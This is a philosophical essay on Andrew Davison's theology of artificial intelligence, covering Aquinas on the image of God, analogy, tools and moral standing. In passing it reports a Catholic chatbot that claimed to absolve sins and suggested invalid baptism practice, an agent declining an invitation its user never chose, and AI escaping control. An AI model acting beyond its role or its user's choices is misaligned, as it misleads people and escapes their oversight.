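This reply is weaker for models that also learn from pictures or from a robot's sensors. A defender can say that finding patterns in pictures is still not grasping what blueness is. That may be right, but the reply then no longer rests on the machine's isolation from the world. The defender has to explain what grasping a universal involves beyond sorting things correctly and reasoning about them. Aquinas explains it by arguing that the intellect is immaterial, a claim Davison prefers not to insist on.

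Textbooks define AI by its goals, such as matching human performance, more than by what sort of thing it is. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, doubts that AI could develop two of Aquinas's intellectual virtues. The first is understanding, by which people see for themselves that good is to be pursued, and the second is wisdom, which considers the highest causes and ultimately God. Wisdom matters here because Aquinas places the image of God in an aptitude for knowing and loving God, and a machine could be brilliant at engineering without that aptitude.

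Tabaczek also thinks that moral virtue involves emotions, which computers are usually said to lack. This is a weaker objection to a machine's bearing God's image, because Aquinas holds that angels have no bodily passions, and Tabaczek grants that one could call them virtuous. A creature in God's image must be able to love, but for Aquinas love can be an act of the will, without bodily passion.

A machine would have the strongest claim to bear God's image if the image were only a matter of what its bearers do. It might manage forests or fisheries better than people have. But stewards also accept their task and answer for how they carry it out. A thermostat that controls a greenhouse does neither, and nobody thinks God has entrusted the greenhouse to it. Davison has also said that being in God's image means, among other things, being a maker. He was talking about the people who build AI, but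 a machine that designed things of its own could be described the same way.

He added that people pass on what they are to what they make, which might suggest that they also pass on the image of God, as Adam did to Seth. Aquinas, however, distinguishes a king's image in his son, who shares his nature, from his image on a coin, which does not. A model trained on human writing seems more like the coin. It bears our likeness, but Aquinas would not call it an image of God unless it had understanding of its own.

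The third account, that the image lies in relationship, leaves more room for machines. The Jewish philosopher Martin Buber distinguished between meeting something as a "Thou", a presence to be addressed, and using it as an "It". He thought people could meet even a tree as a Thou. Some theologians infer that people could have such a relationship with a conscious machine, though it would be unequal, like that of a teacher with a pupil, and no substitute for human company. The inference is sound, but being met as a Thou does not put a machine in God's image, any more than it does a tree. For that, the machine would have to be able to respond to God, which again seems to require a mind.

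A capable machine with no understanding could therefore imitate a steward or a friend without bearing the image of God. If a machine did understand, and could know and love God, Davison's premises would give him little reason to deny that it bears the image merely because people built it. He could still doubt that any machine will meet that condition.

### Davison's own answer

In *The Theology of Artificial Intelligence lecture*, given to school students, Davison (2025) asks whether an AI could have a soul, be made in the image of God, sin, be redeemed, relate to Christ or have an eternal destiny. He says "I suppose those are all good questions" but does not answer them. He is not sure that anyone will ever build a conscious computer, and thinks it "a complete jump" to expect one because computers can recognise cats or write sentences. But he is "not averse to it being possible; maybe it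 is".

AI has become much more capable since that lecture. This weakens the doubt Davison expressed there about whether machines will ever match the range of human abilities. It does less to weaken his doubt about whether such abilities bring conscious experience. His main complaint is that speculation distracts from what AI is already doing to jobs and people's attention. That is a reason for most theologians to work on something else, and Davison accepts that some should take up the speculative questions.

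According to The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden* (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic met religious leaders and asked them to consider whether its models might be conscious.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, focuses on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII had addressed the condition of industrial workers. The new letter defends the dignity of work and bases human dignity on creation in the image of God. Davison's account of the image supports that defence whether or not machines are intelligent, because a dignity that God gives does not depend on humans being more intelligent than machines.

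The Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, agrees with the Pope about human dignity but thinks it needs no theological foundation. He bases it on how people respond to one another. They give each other names and treat even the dead with solemnity, whereas "a robot that has stopped working is a piece of rubbish". On this view, asking whether silicon could be intelligent misses what makes people matter. Harcourt's account supports the dignity of people with dementia, whose importance to others does not depend on their ability to think. It gives less support to the dignity of an alien, because he traces these responses to our biology as members of one species. Davison can explain why a rational alien would matter even if no human felt anything for it, and the same reasoning would apply to a machine that could know and love God.

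## What Davison says AI is, and what moral standing it has

Davison's papers on AI are about the systems people already use, not imaginary machines that reason and pray. In *AI meets theology*, an interview with his new college, Christ Church, Oxford, he says he is not an ethicist by training and is more interested in what AI is and how we should talk about it. One of his papers is about the words we use for what computers do, and another is about the role of computers in human actions. Both rest on a view of how the technology works, which he has explained most plainly for non-specialists.

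### Patterns without understanding

In his 2025 lecture, Davison describes AI as "an enormous exercise in finding patterns in data". He starts with a chart of the heights and weights of children in a school class. A straight line through the points has the form

weight = a × height + b

where *a* sets the slope of the line and *b* sets how high it sits. Anyone who has found good values for these two numbers, or parameters, can put the data aside and use the line, which predicts that a child 148 cm tall will weigh about 52 kg. ChatGPT, he says, probably does something similar with about 200 billion parameters. He compares them to dials. In training, the system guesses at an example, and a small turn of the dials makes it a little better or worse. Billions of such adjustments leave the dials well set.

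In *AI-generated theology is not the real thing*, Davison (2024) tests a Roman Catholic chatbot called Justin. Its makers had stopped presenting it as a priest after it suggested that a sports drink could be used for a baptism and tried to absolve someone's sins. Davison asked it how many wills Christ has, whether Julian of Norwich is a saint and whether the Bible contains errors. He found the answers "immensely impressive". Yet he opens the article by saying that AI "cannot understand anything". He thinks training has captured the structure of human thought well enough that the answers to human questions reflect human wisdom, or sometimes human folly.

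Davison's main quibble was that Justin thought lying was always a sin. Davison thinks that if a killer comes to the door and asks whether any women are at home, the right answer is "No", because the man is really asking whether he can kill your sister. Justin may have been too rigid, but that isn't evidence that it lacked understanding, since Aquinas also taught that every lie is a sin.

Davison repeated the denial in his 2025 question-and-answer session for Westminster Abbey, saying of AI that "there's no thing there that knows anything". The image of the dials supports this by showing how a system could answer well without understanding. It doesn't prove that understanding is absent, because brain cells could also be described only in terms of signals and adjustments.

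In reply, Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues, including Davison, draw on the philosopher Anthony Kenny in *Assessing deep learning* (2023). Kenny argued that knowing is an ability of a whole person or animal, not a state of one of its parts. A bus timetable, for example, contains the departure times but does not know them. This is a good reason not to say that a brain knows things, and so not to argue that a computer must know things because it resembles a brain. But it does not explain why a whole machine with the right abilities would not know things.

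Davison also doubts that AI produces anything genuinely new. He told the Abbey's students that it "just reshuffles the cards", though he allowed that it might spot connections nobody had noticed, or show us Mozart trying to be Beethoven. In 2026, after he spoke, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had long tried and failed to prove. The systems could not have copied those proofs from their training data, because nobody had written them. The proofs may combine known techniques, but so do most human proofs. So either reshuffling can produce something genuinely new, or the systems do more than reshuffle.

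The new proofs count against Davison's doubt about novelty, but they don't refute his denial that AI understands. A proof is correct if each step follows from earlier ones, and fairly simple software can check that without understanding any mathematics. His denial would be harder to defend if a system could also explain its theorem and apply it elsewhere.

### How a computer remembers

At conferences in Cambridge, Davison noticed computer scientists and humanities scholars talking past one another when they used words such as "remember", "create" and "solve". Such usage is an example of what scholastic philosophers called analogy, the use of one word for different things in senses that are related but not identical. A computer does not remember as we do, but the two senses of "remember" are related, unlike the "bark" of a dog and the "bark" of a tree.

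In *Machine Learning and Theological Traditions of Analogy* (2021), Davison explores accounts of analogy in Aquinas and two later scholastics, Thomas de Vio Cajetan and Francisco Suárez. The accounts differ over what justifies extending a word to something new. Some emphasise the speaker's ingenuity, while others require a real connection between the things the word describes.

The word "remember" illustrates the range. If someone says that a mattress remembers the shape of a sleeper, the comparison is apt but depends a good deal on the speaker's wit. Cajetan's favoured kind of analogy is stricter and works like a mathematical proportion. For example, 2 is to 4 as 50 is to 100, although 2 and 50 are far apart. In the same way, a stored file might be to a laptop's later output as a memory is to a person's later behaviour. This compares two relationships, so the file need not be much like a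 memory.

A connection through the human maker is more solid, because it exists whatever anyone says about it. Aquinas's standard example is "healthy", which describes an animal first of all, but also medicine, because medicine causes health in animals. A computer remembers addresses in a similar sense, because people who forget addresses built it to store them. However, this does not give the computer a memory of its own, just as calling medicine healthy does not mean that the medicine itself is in good health.

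Davison also considers a connection between humans and computers through God, the source of both. Aquinas held that whatever is good in creatures exists first, and more perfectly, in God. If the power to retain the past is such a good, a computer might have a faint share in it rather than merely sharing the name. This share would be a vestige of God rather than his image.

In the 2021 paper, Davison warns against treating computers as either simply equivalent to us or completely different, but in 2025 he says flatly that AI is "not intelligent". These statements are consistent if he means that AI does not know things in the primary sense, as people do. A chatbot could still "know" the date of a council through its connection with people who know it, just as medicine is called "healthy" through its connection with people's health. Analogy allows this use of the word, but we have to study the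 machine to find out whether it also has some knowledge of its own.

Careless wording about AI has practical consequences. Segessenmann and colleagues point out that "learning" suggests a human ability to cope with new surroundings, which makes people trust a system too much, while "bias" suggests bad intentions. They prefer the term "extended intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Davison likes the phrase because it makes clear that the human being is still the intelligent party and uses the computer as a tool.

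### The sculptor and the chisel

In *Tools are for the worker*, Davison (2024) argues that machine learning is what scholastics call an instrumental cause, something that acts only because an agent moves it. The paper appeared in *Contesting Computer Anthropologies*, an issue of Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences whose editorial he co-wrote. A computer anthropology is a picture of human beings as a kind of computer. Davison resists that picture by giving human makers and users the primary place.

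His usual example is a sculptor with a chisel. If we had to name one cause of the statue, we would name the sculptor, but Aquinas also recognised a sense in which the chisel produces it. He distinguished what a tool does by its own nature from what it does in the hands of its user. An axe cuts because it is sharp, but it makes a bed only because a carpenter guides it.

A language model fits this account fairly well. By its own nature it predicts which words are likely to come next. When a solicitor uses it to draft a contract, her purpose makes the result a contract and not just plausible legal prose. The model still contributes, and may let her do things she could not do alone. Davison adds that the nature of a tool leaves a trace on the product. For example, people can learn to spot the phrases that chatbots often use. Tools also exist for the people who use them, so an employer who rearranged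 people's working lives to suit the software would wrongly be making people serve the tool.

Pope Leo XIV has also called AI "above all else a tool". In *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, Reilly (2026) says the Pope was opposing exaggerated claims that AI could rival human intelligence and personality, but finds the description incomplete. The 2023 paper that Davison co-wrote also goes beyond that description, in a way. It says that AI applications "are not merely neutral or passive instruments" and have their own kind of agency, because they change the habits and surroundings of their users. Davison's later account can accommodate this kind of influence, since a chisel also shapes how a sculptor works. It is harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper's other claim that AI systems make decisions in ways no human planned.

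AI agents make that problem more urgent. Segessenmann and Stadelmann (2026), in *AI*, explain that an agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools such as a web browser or the controls of a computer. The model still predicts the next word, but the loop lets it plan and carry out long tasks for its user. Some agents now act through people's accounts without waiting for a request.

Something can act unprompted and still be an instrument. An arrow keeps flying after the archer lets go, and an alarm clock rings while its owner is asleep. But suppose a woman tells an agent to manage her diary, and it declines an invitation from her sister. She started the agent, but she never chose that action or even thought of it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, defines an agent by its internal architecture. On such a definition, software could be an agent in its own right and also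 someone's instrument. It would be more like a servant than a chisel, and Aquinas calls a servant an instrument too.

### Who is to blame

A moral agent is a being that can bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe consideration for its own sake. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Most of Davison's explicit claims about the moral position of AI are about agency.

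He told the Abbey's students that AI systems "don't really do things. We do things with them." His example is an AI weapon that kills a civilian. Nobody could escape blame by saying the computer did it, because a court would ask whether someone had made a mistake or designed the system badly. He takes a similar view of moral advice. Before the mid-twentieth century, the Catholic Church had enormous manuals on what to say to people in confession, and someone could train a chatbot on them. It might give good answers, but he thinks a person with a troubled conscience would be better off with "a clumsy real person with a good will".

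Davison has good reason to say that the weapon would not be to blame, but it is less certain that someone always is. Thousands of people may have helped build a system that does something none of them could have foreseen, and the 2023 paper treats responsibility in such cases as an open question. Courts can make a company pay for a defective product even if nobody was careless, but paying compensation does not make it guilty. Davison's principle works best as a rule for the future, under which anyone who uses such a system accepts responsibility for what it does.

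Two professors of philosophy and computing, writing in the National Catholic Reporter, apply medieval ideas about intellect and will to AI and cautiously compare developers to God. In their account, developers supply the system's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and responds. The professors use the comparison to explore how a system and its designers might share responsibility. Davison's view rules out such sharing because he thinks the machine has no responsibility.

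### Ordinary catastrophes

Davison worries mostly about things that are already happening with AI. He asks who will have a job, whether the work will be tedious or badly paid, and where the profits will go. People in poor countries label much of the training data for low wages. Face and voice recognition has worked better for some groups than for others. Social media companies use AI to capture and sell our attention, which he considers a religious question as well as an economic one. He is less troubled by the energy AI uses, and suggests that people who fly should think about their flights first.

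He also expects "far less spectacular catastrophes" than the emergence of a self-conscious machine. Trading software, for example, might perform brilliantly until it reached a gap in its abilities, and then crash the stock market. Davison belongs to the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence, whose ethicists want to work with people who make and use AI to develop professional standards like doctors' commitment to do no harm.

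The spectacular catastrophe Davison has in mind is an AI that becomes conscious, improves itself and takes over the world. This combines two separate dangers, because a system could escape human control without being conscious, just as the trading software could ruin investors without being conscious. Segessenmann and colleagues similarly warn that "powerful (but mindless) technologies" could do catastrophic damage. Doubting that machines can be conscious is therefore no reason to worry less about controlling them.

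### Can an instrument matter for its own sake?

Davison's account of tools also seems to imply that AI is not a moral patient, meaning that nobody can wrong it. In his lecture he describes AI as "only a tool" and quotes Aquinas as saying that a tool is "not valued for its own sake".

But an instrument can still have moral standing. Aquinas follows Aristotle in calling a servant a living instrument, who acts at a master's command but through his own will. He also calls Christ's humanity an instrument of his divinity, and says that it too acted through its own will. No Christian would conclude that Christ's humanity was valuable only for its usefulness. The people who called slaves living tools were right that slaves carried out other people's purposes, but wrong to treat them as nothing more than tools.

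An instrument is defined by its role in an action, so calling AI an instrument leaves open whether it can suffer or whether anything matters to it. Davison's case against moral standing for AI therefore has to rest on his denial that there is a subject inside the machine. If he is right about that, AI has no standing of its own, even when it acts as independently as a servant.

The 2023 paper makes the fullest argument for the denial. It draws on enactivism, the view that a mind arises from a living organism's efforts to maintain itself in its surroundings. Hunger matters to an animal because it will die without food. On this view, a simulated body does not feel hunger, any more than simulated rain is wet, and a computer may solve problems but has none of its own. The paper therefore plays down the fear that people might make artificial agents suffer, perhaps in vast numbers, and warns against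 treating AI as someone rather than something.

This argument goes further than the image of the dials because it gives a reason why better performance would not produce a subject, but it is also more open to dispute. The comparison with rain assumes that hunger is like wetness, which a simulation only depicts, and not like arithmetic, which a computer really does. The paper describes its account of the difference between human and machine understanding as "highly contested". Davison also seems to leave more room for doubt than enactivism does, since he does not rule out conscious machines in the future.

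The same disagreement now divides AI companies. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models, whereas Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious. Davison's view of present systems is close to Suleyman's. But if the best argument for that view depends on a contested theory of life, some uncertainty is reasonable. That uncertainty could justify easy precautions against cruelty, even if the models probably feel nothing.

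Precautions do harm if they encourage people to think of software as a person. Segessenmann and colleagues note that companies design some chatbots to give an illusion of mutual care, and that people already trust computers too readily. A company could reduce that harm by protecting its models without advertising them as friends. Protecting a model also would not make it responsible for its actions. We owe a dog decent treatment, but if it bites a child, we blame the owner. Likewise, even if the weapon Davison describes turned out to have feelings, the people who deployed it would still be responsible for the civilian's death.
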